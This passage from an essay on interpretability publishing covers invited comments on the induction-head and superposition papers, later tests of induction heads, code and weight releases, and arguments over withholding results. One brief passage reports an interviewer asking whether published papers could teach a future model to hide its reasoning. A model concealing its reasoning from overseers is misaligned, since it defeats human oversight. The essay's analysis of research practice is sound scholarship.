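In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never meant that adversarial examples couldn't be bugs, only that fixing bugs wouldn't get rid of all of them. They promised to make this explicit in the paper. The misreading was easy, given the title and the abstract's claim that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed" to non-robust features. By the end of the discussion, the claim was narrower and clearer, and the evidence for it was stronger.

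The replies were less complete on theory. In a side note, Nakkiran called the group's formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous because every possible dataset has such features under that definition. The group discussed his experiments at length in their reply but did not address this objection. An editor at a strict journal might have insisted on an answer.

Even so, few conference papers are examined this well. Distill's editors could arrange the comments because the paper was already famous, but the comments couldn't have stopped publication because the paper was already out. The editors also chose the commenters, and the circle was small: Goh and Nakkiran both had posts at OpenAI, where Olah worked. Olah had no stake in the paper, though, which came from MIT. When Anthropic's team adopted the format, it chose the commenters for its own papers.

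### Two tests of induction heads

Olsson and colleagues credited the discussion article as an inspiration for inviting comments on their March 2022 paper about induction heads. The simplest kind of induction head works with an attention head in another layer, called a previous-token head, which attaches to each token (a word or piece of a word) a note of the token before it. The induction head then looks back for a token whose note matches the current token. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it finds "sat", whose note is "cat", and makes "sat" more likely to come next. This works for any pair of words, even random ones, so the network doesn't need to have memorised the phrase.

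Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, reported a direct test of this description in small models with two attention layers. A head gives each earlier token a weight. Redwood's researchers replaced a head's real weights with idealised ones that followed the description exactly, then measured the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts text. Deleting a head increases the loss, and they calculated how much of that increase the idealised version avoided. It avoided 99% for the previous-token head and about 65% for the induction head. Adding matches on two preceding tokens instead of one recovered another 10% for the induction head, which left about a quarter of its contribution unexplained.

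Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, searched for induction heads in two larger public models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. He gave them a long Harry Potter passage whose first paragraph appeared again later, and looked for heads that met the paper's criterion. He found likely candidates in both, mostly from the middle layers onwards, and built an interactive page where readers could inspect every head. He also disagreed with the paper's speculation about how much text a model needs before induction heads form. In his experiments four tokens were enough, and he thought the amount depended on the data.

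Both comments are useful, and Scherlis's is more exact than most peer reviews. But neither tests the claim that made the paper important, that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. Scherlis checked the mechanism in two-layer models. Lieberum showed that similar heads exist in larger models, but not how much they contribute to in-context learning there. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that they had removed individual heads only in their small models, because the experiment was too expensive to run on the large ones.

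### Superposition and its replications

The second paper, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), came out in September and returned to superposition, the sharing of neurons described in *Zoom In*. It proposed that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions, which causes some confusion between them.

To show that this can happen, they trained a tiny network to squeeze a list of n features, x, into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild the list:

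x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is the table of weights that compresses the features, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The simplest case has two features and room for one number. The network can give the features weights of 1 and −1, so that it stores x₁ − x₂. It then decodes a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. If only one feature is present, it recovers both values exactly. If both are present, they partly cancel and the output is wrong. Storing both works better when features are rare, because they seldom coincide. When they are common, the network does better to keep only the more important one. Elhage and colleagues found abrupt switches between these strategies, and regular geometric arrangements when many features had to share a few dimensions.

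Ten comments follow the paper, and six of them report reproducing parts of it.

| Who | Affiliation given | What they reproduced | What they added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kshitij Sachan | Redwood Research | All the plots on basic superposition and on the abrupt switches, plus one on geometry | The switches look quite different with other functions in place of ReLU |
| Tom McGrath | DeepMind | The experiments on basic superposition and on the switches | An exact solution for two features and one number |
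| Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing | OpenAI | Similar plots for the basic results, the geometry and sudden jumps during training | No new results |
| Spencer Becker-Kahn | Future of Humanity Institute | Key graphs from the basic results | Very small models that fit the paper's picture of geometry and training |
| Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer | Independent, MIRI and Anthropic | Several results | A way to train toy models whose neurons each have one meaning |
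| Marius Hobbhahn | University of Tübingen | The basic results and the whole section on individual neurons | A replication of most of a follow-up paper |

McGrath's comment did the most to change the understanding of the paper's results. He solved the two-feature case with algebra, leaving out the constants b, and found a solution that the team had missed. If both features are common and important, the network can give them the same weight, about 0.71. It then rebuilds each feature as the average of the two, so its outputs for both are the same. McGrath also showed that the network can have two stable solutions at once, which might explain the sudden jumps during training. In their printed reply, the team admitted that they hadn't realised the equal-weight solution was possible unless the features tended to occur together.

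According to Elhage and colleagues, the replicators worked from an early draft and wrote their own code. At least four gave the team their results early enough to affect the paper. That is much more than a conference could expect from its reviewers. The replications also rule out the most basic worry, that a bug in Anthropic's code produced the patterns.

The comments section also kept growing after publication, which a journal's reviews rarely do. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, reported that a sparse autoencoder could recover the original features from toy data almost perfectly, though their first attempt on a real language model was inconclusive. Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave a mathematical reason for a regularity the paper had noted but not explained. Neel Nanda described a test that the theory could have failed. Other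 researchers had trained a model to play the board game Othello and couldn't find the board state stored as simple directions. Olah predicted that the directions existed but stood for different features. Nanda found that the model recorded each piece as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white, and once he labeled the pieces that way, the simple directions appeared.

### Who chose the commenters

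In both papers, the authors chose who would comment. For the superposition paper, they invited researchers they had already discussed their early results with. Two of the authors wrote one of the ten comments, and a third, Schiefer, helped write another. Jermyn was independent at the time but later joined Anthropic's interpretability team.

None of the twelve comments on Anthropic's two papers argues that a main claim is wrong. In Distill's discussion, Goh and Nakkiran seriously weakened a simple reading of the paper under discussion, and Wallace (2019) argued in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that its central experiment was only a special case of learning from another model's errors. One innocent explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's papers were right about most of what the commenters could test. Toy models are small enough for anyone to rebuild, and their results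 held up.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much toy models reveal about real networks, and no commenter pressed them on it. This question became central to the dispute about neurons in 2026. A sceptic who could delay publication might have demanded evidence from a real network, although in 2022 nobody had a good way to provide it.

The invited comments were better than ordinary peer review at checking whether results could be reproduced, but worse at making authors defend the conclusions they drew from those results. Someone who has seen the early drafts, likes the project and hopes to work with the team is well placed to rerun the code, though much less likely to write that the main claim needs a different kind of evidence.

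### What became of the claim about large models

Later research on induction heads provides a rough check on what the commenters missed. Conferences published some of it, but the early conference papers didn't challenge the claim about the heads' role in in-context learning either. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), which ICML accepted, described the heads as possibly critical for in-context learning and studied how they form in small models trained on artificial data.

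Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the kind of experiment that the original paper had lacked. They took two open models with 8 and 20 billion parameters and disabled the 1% or 3% of heads that behaved most like induction heads, replacing each head's output with its average. They then tested few-shot learning, in which the model has to follow the pattern of worked examples in its prompt. In one task the smaller model had to recognise strings of letters that repeat, such as XHXH. With ten examples it was right 91% of the time. Disabling 3% of its heads cut this to 52%, about the same as guessing, while disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers cut it only to 80%. Blocking only the heads' ability to attend to what had followed similar tokens earlier did nearly as much harm. These results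 looked like strong support for the claim.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, and ICML accepted it too. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, which other researchers had since discovered and which produce a compact signal for the task itself, such as "give the opposite". To find function vector heads, they used a form of activation patching. They shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, then replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts.

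Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly different heads, but a head that scores highly as one tends to score fairly highly as the other. Disabling the top induction heads therefore disables some function vector heads as well. When Yin and Steinhardt left the strongest function vector heads alone and disabled only the remaining induction heads, few-shot accuracy barely fell. In models with over a billion parameters, it fell about as much as when they disabled random heads. Accuracy still fell a lot when they disabled function vector heads but spared the top induction heads. In their smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds mattered about equally, so results from small models would have been misleading.

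This probably explains much of the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova, who didn't separate the two kinds, but it may not explain all of it. Yin and Steinhardt's largest models had about 7 billion parameters, and their tasks were in ordinary language, whereas recognising XHXH is close to what an induction head does anyway. Repeating the letter tasks on the larger models with the overlap removed would help settle it.

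The original claim also holds up in part because of how Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They knew that most people meant few-shot learning by the term, explained why they preferred their own measure, and admitted that it didn't isolate specific abilities. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function vector heads on that measure in models above 345 million parameters, though the margin shrank as models got larger. They also found that many function vector heads are induction heads early in training and change later. Induction heads could therefore be important for how models develop in-context learning even if the finished model depends on something else.

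Other work has complicated the account but not overturned it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that induction heads get worse at learning from a prompt when researchers disable a separate group of heads that match contexts. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) confirmed in eight small open models that the strongest induction head helps the model copy, but found that removing the non-attention part of the same layer hurt at least as much as removing the head. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still treats the evidence for attention-only models as causal and says the mechanism in larger models is more complex.

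Later work has therefore supported Olsson and colleagues' caution about their evidence more than their bold hypothesis. It took almost three years for anyone to publish the test that separated the two kinds of head. Peer reviewers in 2022 couldn't have asked for that test, since nobody had described function vector heads yet. But they could have asked for more few-shot tests, or for a different term for what the paper measured, as Yin and Steinhardt later recommended.

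In 2022, Olsson and colleagues thanked Jacob Steinhardt, among other researchers, for detailed correspondence. Yin and Steinhardt in turn thanked Nanda, one of the original authors, for feedback on their paper challenging the claim. Friendly contacts evidently didn't prevent a serious challenge, but it came as a separate paper, and a reader who opens the 2022 article sees only the two supportive comments.

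### Comments after 2022

The practice seems to have faded. When the team used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a small language model in 2023, it published one outside comment, from Nanda. He repeated the method on an open model and found that the core results held. He also found that more than half of his features hardly ever fired and that nearly all of these pointed in the same direction, but he couldn't work out what the direction meant.

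Anthropic's largest interpretability papers of 2024 and 2025 appear to have had no comments section, although they made broader claims about much bigger models. Casper's criticism of the 2024 paper appeared on a forum, where readers of the paper might not find it. Invited comments returned in July 2026 with the responses to the global workspace paper.

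## Whether outsiders can check and reuse the work

In 2022, researchers at several organisations reproduced Anthropic's superposition results from scratch, which they could do because the models were tiny. Nobody outside the company can do the same for a paper about Claude. Both kinds of paper are free to read on the Thread, so neither "open" nor "closed" describes it well.

People need different things from a paper, and a publisher can offer any of them without the others. A teacher who wants to reuse a diagram needs a licence. A sceptic would like the reviews, the code that produced the results, and the model's weights, which are needed to repeat the measurements. Researchers also rely on internal tools that they may never mention in their papers, such as a private website for browsing neurons.

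### What came with four papers

*Zoom In*, which opened Distill's Circuits thread in 2020, studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that anyone could download. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, December 2021) analysed transformers with at most two layers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) used sparse autoencoders to extract up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. The two circuit tracing papers of March 2025 traced how such features influenced one another, mainly in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

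| | *Zoom In* | *A Mathematical Framework* | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Circuit tracing papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to read | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licence for reuse | Creative Commons Attribution | None stated | Apparently none | Apparently none |
| Public reviews | Not required in the thread | None | None | None |
| Code | Source of the article; feature visualization code already public | PySvelte, for interactive diagrams | No training code | Graph viewer at first; tracing library two months later |
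| Model weights | Already public | Not among the released resources | Closed, as were the autoencoders | Closed, but the later library runs on open models |
| Internal tools | Main tools public | Garcon described but not released | Not released | The team's working viewer released |

A reader with some skill who doubted *Zoom In* could, without needing anyone's permission, load the network, find the connections between two curve detectors, and check whether the positive weights lay along a curve.

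*A Mathematical Framework* gave readers less to work with, and an error in it shows why that matters. To measure how strongly each attention head in the first layer feeds into each head in the second, the team multiplied the relevant weight matrices and took the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Their software library sped up this calculation by moving a matrix from one end of the product to the other. That shortcut preserves the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, because Tr(AB) = Tr(BA), but it can change the norm. For example, AB can have a norm of 0 when BA has a norm of 1.

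Elhage and colleagues later added a correction to the paper for one diagram that had made the connections between heads look simpler than they were. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads rely on both a previous-token head and a head that attends to several preceding tokens.

The released resources included a set of exercises and PySvelte, but not the faulty library or the models' weights. An outsider could have trained a similar model and redrawn the diagram, but if it had looked different, they couldn't have known whether the code or the model had caused the difference. With the original weights, they could have recalculated the norms in a few lines of code.

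Readers of *Scaling Monosemanticity* could look at displays of selected features but couldn't run the model or the autoencoders. For a short time they could also talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model in which Anthropic kept one feature turned up. It brought every conversation back to the Golden Gate Bridge. Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic told Latent Space that the team later realised the feature was closer to awe at the bridge's beauty. Thousands of people could see that the feature had an effect, but they couldn't turn up a different feature for comparison or test the feature's label on their own texts.

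Even the displays can mislead a careful reader. Anthropic's circuit tracing papers show what each feature responds to using examples from a public dataset, but the researchers chose the labels using internal displays built from other data. In April 2025, Anthropic warned that some of the public displays were too narrow. In its public display, a feature labeled "bomb" appeared to be specifically about making bombs. But when the researchers tried more varied prompts, a username containing "bombayrocks" activated it more strongly than any example in the display, and more strongly than a question about how to make a bomb. The label described the feature better than the published examples did, so a reader who checked it against those examples could have concluded that it was wrong.

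### The website and the model

If Distill had published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, readers would have had a Creative Commons licence, the source of the web page and, if the paper had gone through the journal's ordinary process, probably reviews. They still wouldn't have had Claude 3 Sonnet, because a journal can't release a model that belongs to someone else. Distill's review worksheet included a question about how easily others could replicate a result, so reviewers could have marked the paper down.

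In June 2024, OpenAI released code and trained sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, an old model whose weights were already public. For GPT-4, it offered only a viewer for some of the features. This is close to a controlled comparison because the company, method and date were the same, and what OpenAI released depended on which model it had studied.

Google DeepMind went further that summer with Gemma Scope, which released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. It released a second set, for Gemma 3, in December 2025. Training autoencoders for every layer of several models is expensive, and a university group that downloads them can go straight to experiments. OpenAI also published code for its sparse transformers, and Anthropic for its improved Jacobian lens. Companies that publish their own research can therefore still be quite open, though mostly about models much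 less capable than their best.

The choice of model doesn't fully explain why weights go unpublished. Anthropic didn't publish the weights of its two-layer transformers with the 2021 paper. Those models had no commercial value, so protecting a product can't have been the reason, and it is hard to see how anyone could have misused them. Perhaps nobody thought publishing the weights was worth the trouble. The paper gave the number and size of the attention heads, so others could train similar models, and several groups reproduced its general results on induction heads.

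The missing licence and reviews are easier to attribute to the change of venue. Distill gave every article a licence. Anthropic could quickly add one to the Thread, but adding reviews would require finding reviewers.

### Garcon and its substitutes

A large model can be hard to study even when outsiders have its weights. A model with tens of billions of parameters usually won't fit on one graphics processor, and the ordinary way of inspecting a network in a notebook stops working when the model is split across several machines. Outsiders who pay to use Claude through a commercial interface get its answers but can't see the activity inside the model.

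Anthropic's team built Garcon, a tool for examining and changing the activity inside a model. A researcher starts a server that holds the model and connects to it from a notebook (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *Garcon*, 2021). The researcher can then attach a "probe", a small piece of code, at named points in the model. The probe runs whenever information passes through that point, and it can record a neuron's activity or change it. For example, a researcher can set a neuron to zero and see how the model's predictions differ.

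The probes run on the server, which greatly reduces how much data has to be copied. For example, a researcher who wants to know what each neuron responds to can feed in millions of passages and have the server keep only the ten that activate each neuron most. Sending all of the model's activations back to the notebook would make the same search orders of magnitude slower.

The team used Garcon for essentially all of its interpretability work, and other teams at Anthropic adopted it. Garcon also supported an internal website where researchers could edit a text and watch the model's activity change. The site doesn't appear in *A Mathematical Framework*, although Elhage and colleagues called it very important to how their thinking developed. Readers of the paper had none of the tools that had helped the team reach its conclusions.

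Garcon was only about 1,000 lines of code, but it depended on Anthropic's own model code and computing cluster, so it would have been nearly useless elsewhere. This was probably a bigger reason than secrecy for keeping it internal. Elhage and colleagues invited people at other AI labs to get in touch if they wanted to build something similar, but an independent researcher with a laptop needed a different tool.

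After Neel Nanda left Anthropic's interpretability team and tried to do research on his own, he became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling", as he wrote in the documentation for TransformerLens. There was plenty of good free software for training and running language models, but very little for examining what happens inside them, so he wrote TransformerLens. It loads an open model such as GPT-2, stores any internal activations the user asks for, and lets the user edit or remove parts of the model as it runs. Nanda said that Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, heavily influenced its core features.

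This supports describing tools even when nobody can release them, though Nanda learned about Garcon by using it at work, not from the article. There he saw how much getting results quickly improved his research. Outsiders got a substitute largely because he wanted similar tools after he left.

### Circuit tracing on open models

Anthropic released a more useful piece of software with the circuit tracing papers, the interface the team uses to inspect its results. Ameisen told Latent Space that the interface was messier than the papers' hand-drawn diagrams, but that it had taken much more work and was where the team did its actual research.

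The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the parts of a language model that aren't attention heads, using features meant to be easier to interpret than the originals. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The researchers replace the original parts with the transcoder, run a prompt, and calculate how much each active feature influences the others and the final answer. They draw this as an attribution graph, with the features as points and the influences as lines. Error nodes stand for whatever the transcoder failed to imitate.

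At first, an outsider with the viewer still had to write the code that produces the graphs. Anthropic released a library for this in May 2025, about two months after the papers. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, researchers can use it to build graphs for open-weight models, share them with notes, and change a feature's value to test whether the model's output changes as the graph predicts. Anthropic's examples used Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. People who don't program can make graphs on Neuronpedia. Anthropic also posted graphs that it hadn't yet analysed and invited others to study them.

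The release depended heavily on other organisations. Two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the library, and Decode Research built the Neuronpedia version. The graphs for Gemma used transcoders from DeepMind's Gemma Scope project. Anthropic had kept its own model closed, so outsiders could use its method only on a competitor's open model.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire's researchers tested circuit tracing on a problem with a known answer. They used Anthropic's viewer but wrote their own code to build the graphs. They gave GPT-2 Small the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". A sensible continuation is a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna and two co-authors had found neurons in this model that together suppress earlier years and promote later ones. If circuit tracing works, it should reveal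 a similar mechanism without the researchers specifying where to look.

Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens of text. For each of the model's ten most likely answers, the researchers picked the 16 features with the most influence on it. They then tried about a hundred starting years and recorded which answers each feature promoted.

Several of the features favoured later years, and they also fired before large numbers in ordinary text. One responded to a later date written in Roman numerals. But some made less sense than the neurons from 2023. A highly influential feature promoted years whose last two digits were above 60, almost regardless of when the war began, so it could favour 1762 as the end of a war that started in 1790. Another had an effect only when the starting year was 1711, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison. A third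 promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another, unexpectedly, promoted even numbers after odd ones and fired on the "and" in "pros and cons", as if it represented opposites in general.

Goodfire's researchers concluded that the method had found relevant structure with far less manual work than the original study, but that the overall result was less clean. They thought part of the difference might be because they chose all the features from a single prompt, whereas the 2023 study combined many prompts. They also displayed features they had picked by hand for being clear or interesting, so Casper's complaint about cherry-picking applies here too.

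I consider it a partial success for the method. Because the model is open, readers can compare two explanations of the same network and see where they disagree. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this for its claims about Haiku, such as that the model plans rhymes in advance. Outsiders can check whether Gemma plans rhymes, but that doesn't settle whether Haiku does.

### The argument for publishing less

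Some safety researchers worry that interpretability results are too easy to reuse. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, argued that people who understand a system can usually improve it, so a discovery meant to make AI safer could also help companies build more powerful models before anyone knows how to control them. Hobbhahn and Chan conceded that interpretability had contributed to very few advances in capabilities, and that most had come from broad insights and trial and error. But they suspected that as findings became more useful for safety, they would also become more useful for capabilities. In that case, the small contribution to capabilities so far might only mean that the findings weren't much use for safety either.

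They proposed that researchers first show work with a high potential for misuse to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish other work widely. They also warned that publishing several minor papers without harm is little evidence that a major one will be safe, because a few decisions probably carry most of the risk.

Chan later recalled, in a comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, that a new architecture called H3 had helped prompt the discussion. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. H3's designers wanted to reduce that computation. They tested whether H3 could continue a repeated pattern as induction heads do, so part of their specification had in effect come from interpretability research.

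The case study's author thought H3 probably wouldn't speed up AI much, but still concluded that most good interpretability research should not be published openly. Chan thought the example shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction. Researchers had tested networks on similar memory puzzles long before anyone described induction heads, so it is easy to exaggerate how much interpretability contributed to H3. But H3 was an ancestor of Mamba, an architecture that several companies have since combined with attention in their language models. Interpretability did influence this work, though nobody can say how much later the same ideas would have arrived without it.

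*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field from Stanford, argues that close study of attention has already led to numerous fundamental improvements in models. The paper offers this as evidence that interpretability is useful, but it also supports Hobbhahn and Chan's worry that interpretability research would lead to such improvements.

Hobbhahn and Chan included several researchers' opinions with their post. Casper pointed out that many methods for making a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse, and that publishing those should be safe. He added that if work is too dangerous to publish, it may be better not to do it. Nanda agreed that the choice of project matters more than the decision to publish. He wanted a large field that included academics. He thought trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse people, especially beginners,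 whose first projects were very unlikely to advance AI by accident.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have preferred a large interpretability community that shared its findings only among members who promised not to use them to make AI more capable. In the comments, James Payor praised the transformer circuits papers but said he still expected that publishing them had been quite harmful. He suggested invitation-only workshops as a safer way to recruit people.

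Much of the disagreement is about how the field makes progress. If the important result will be one deep insight, a small trusted group could find it and keep it private. But another commenter quoted the argument that interpretability is also a technology, and that technologies improve through thousands of small changes by the people who use them. On this view, letting everyone look inside their models fairly easily would be worth having AI advance six months sooner. TransformerLens and the circuit tracing library are good examples of tools that improve through use. A closed group probably could not have found as many bugs or tried the tools on as many models.

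A company that keeps a discovery secret can still use it to improve its next model, so withholding it slows competitors without necessarily slowing AI. Soares's proposal avoids this by including a promise not to use the findings. Casper wanted anyone doing risky research to have no stake in the resulting profits. An ordinary trade secret meets neither condition, although a company could also describe keeping it as a precaution.

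### Whether companies hold results back

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that it generally doesn't publish research aimed at making AI more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It classed mechanistic interpretability as "alignment science", which this policy doesn't cover.

When a reader suggested that more interpretability research should stay private, Olah replied that Anthropic considered no area of research automatically safe to publish. He said staff weighed each release's likely benefit for safety against the risk of accelerating AI, and difficult cases went through a formal review. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company regarded as safe. So Anthropic has said that it could withhold an interpretability result because of the risk of accelerating AI, but it hasn't said that it has done so.

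In 2025, an interviewer from Latent Space asked Ameisen whether published papers might end up in a future model's training data and teach it to hide its reasoning. Ameisen said this was a real trade-off that the team discussed over dinner, but that Anthropic had so far "erred on the side of" publishing because it wanted more people to work on the problem.

Conjecture, the AI safety company whose researchers had commented on the superposition paper, came closest to an explicit policy of secrecy. Under its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, staff marked every project as secret, private or public. The company expected alignment research to sometimes produce ideas for making AI more powerful, and interpretability was then one of its main subjects. It still published a fair amount of its interpretability work, including its early results on sparse autoencoders. Neither Conjecture nor any other company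 seems to have identified a specific interpretability finding that it withheld. This is only weak evidence that nothing was withheld, because announcing a dangerous discovery would defeat much of the purpose of hiding it.

In a 2023 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety, Nanda gave a rough rule for what to hold back. He was most concerned about work closely tied to improving the most advanced models, including attempts to find and fix their faults. He was more relaxed about small models, individual circuits and general methods. If companies followed his rule, they would publish most freely on models that outsiders can already study and withhold more of the research that only the companies can do.

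## Who reads the work and who can contribute

Most people who read a paper never try to repeat the work. Distill's founders cared about these readers because their argument about research debt depended on the idea that one good explanation could save thousands of people time.

### Distill's figures and the Thread's missing ones

In August 2018, Distill's editors reported more than a million unique readers and 2.9 million views. The journal had published only 12 papers, so it had 80,000 readers or more per paper. The editors didn't say how long people stayed, and some presumably left after a few seconds. The papers averaged 23 citations each, or roughly one for every 3,600 readers. Most readers evidently weren't writing papers on the same subjects, which is a good result for a journal meant to explain research.

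More than 6,000 readers opened the notebooks of working code that came with certain articles. The editors put this at about 3% of the people who viewed those articles, which implies an audience of around 200,000. That many readers is a lot for research code, though the editors had no figure for how many of them ran new experiments.

In her essay for the Topos Institute, Hamidah Oderinwale wrote that Distill had aimed for accessibility but mainly served technical researchers, especially in interpretability. She gave no numbers, and the editors' figures can't be used to check her claim because they don't show who the million readers were.

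Anthropic doesn't seem to have published readership figures for the Transformer Circuits Thread, and nobody seems to have published an average citation count for its papers, so it can't be compared directly with Distill on either measure.

The Thread's citations are hard to count. Every Distill article had a DOI from the start, but Olsson and colleagues' paper on induction heads got one only when they posted it on arXiv, six months after it appeared on the Thread. Oderinwale noted that Google Scholar tends to favour PDFs from scholarly journals, which makes research published as web pages harder to find. For *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" and found only a few dozen papers. They blamed this partly on how much of the field's work is on blogs and forums, though their search also missed papers that don't use the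 phrase.

People who do cite the Thread don't agree on what kind of publication it is. *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe's 2024 history of the field, cites the superposition paper as an arXiv preprint and the 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders as a blog post, although Anthropic published both on the same site.

Specialists clearly read the Thread. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's table of milestones in mechanistic interpretability has 11 entries from 2020 to 2023. Two are Thread papers, *A Mathematical Framework* and *Toy Models of Superposition*, and another is Distill's *Zoom In*. There is much less evidence about whether anyone else reads it.

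### Who gets the citations

The best citation figures cover a much broader subject than interpretability. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They split the credit for each paper among its authors, so if two of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half the paper and half its citations.

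| Group | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Google DeepMind alone | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI alone | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic alone | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

The companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations than any of the six universities. That category is much broader than interpretability, since it includes training methods, testing and bias.

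Anthropic's 131 citations per paper can't be compared with Distill's 23. Anthropic's figure covers all of its research on generative AI, including widely cited work on training models, and some of its papers had been out for several years. Distill's editors counted citations when the journal was seventeen months old.

OpenAlex, the free database that supplied most of the papers, contained nothing from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected the company's research from its website. They also noticed that they had missed an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, so the companies' lead is probably larger than they measured.

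Self-publication doesn't explain that lead, because more than half of the companies' citations went to Google DeepMind, whose papers came from OpenAlex, which leaves out papers that appear only on company websites. Researchers at these companies get cited wherever they publish, perhaps because they have better resources, more famous colleagues or more interesting models. This slightly weakens the founders' original case for Distill, at least for people like themselves. A researcher at Anthropic doesn't need a journal's endorsement to be noticed, though a doctoral student at a small university still might.

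### Long papers and short summaries

Anthropic didn't try very hard to reach newcomers at first. Its web page for Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper has a title, a date and a link, but no summary. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the paper the coolest he had worked on but also "very long and dense and at times confusing". He recorded a three-hour video of himself reading through it, explaining the hard parts and pointing out which sections he thought were a waste of time.

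Olah had co-founded Distill to reduce research debt, but he also helped create some as one of Nanda's co-authors on that paper. The material was new and difficult, though, and the team published exercises and talks alongside the paper.

By March 2025 Anthropic was doing much more for general readers. It released the two circuit tracing papers together with *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary that a newspaper reader could follow. One example concerns a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The researchers found that features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active before the model began the second line. They had expected it to write that line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in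 "green" and didn't rhyme.

Anthropic's summary, which ends with an invitation to apply for jobs, is a very good explanation for general readers. It includes the researchers' mistaken guess, which most press offices would have cut, and an experiment that makes the conclusion believable. Anthropic also admitted that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and that a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours to analyse. But a reader who wants the evidence has to switch to one of two long technical papers, whereas Distill tried to put the evidence in the same article.

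The developer Simon Willison enjoyed the technical versions. He wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a blog post named after Anthropic's summary, that he was delighted that neither paper was a PDF and that both worked on a phone. So the Distill format still appeals to technical people outside the field, even when the contents are harder to understand.

Press coverage started the same day. In *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, Kahn (2025) reported the release for *Fortune* and quoted only Josh Batson of Anthropic. Kahn covered the limitations well, explaining that the method can't capture how the model shifts its attention between parts of a prompt, which Anthropic's summary had left out. He was less careful when he wrote that the findings probably applied to most other language models, although the researchers had studied Claude 3.5 Haiku.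 He also described concepts shared between languages as belonging to the same neurons, although the method was designed to use features instead of neurons.

Batson told Kahn that within "another year or two" people would know more about how models think than about how people think. An outside researcher might have questioned this prediction. It looks optimistic because Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, and Jack Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic a year later.

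This is only one article, and a journalist on a deadline might not have called an outside expert about a journal paper either. But Distill published the reviews of its ordinary articles, so a reporter could have read some criticism and occasionally found a reviewer's name. The March 2025 papers came with nothing comparable. In July 2026, Anthropic partly filled this gap by publishing expert responses with its global workspace paper, although the company chose the experts.

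### Explaining other people's work

Anthropic writes summaries of its own discoveries. Much of Distill's best early work explained other people's discoveries, and a company has little reason to pay for that kind of explanation.

Distill's editors singled out Gabriel Goh's article on momentum as an example. Momentum is a standard technique for training networks in which each adjustment to the weights carries over part of the previous one. Specialists in optimisation had a useful way of thinking about this, which they tended to share at a whiteboard but leave out of their papers. Goh turned it into an interactive diagram. According to the editors, he also found gaps in his own thinking while building it. This is the best support for the founders' claim that explaining an idea can improve it.

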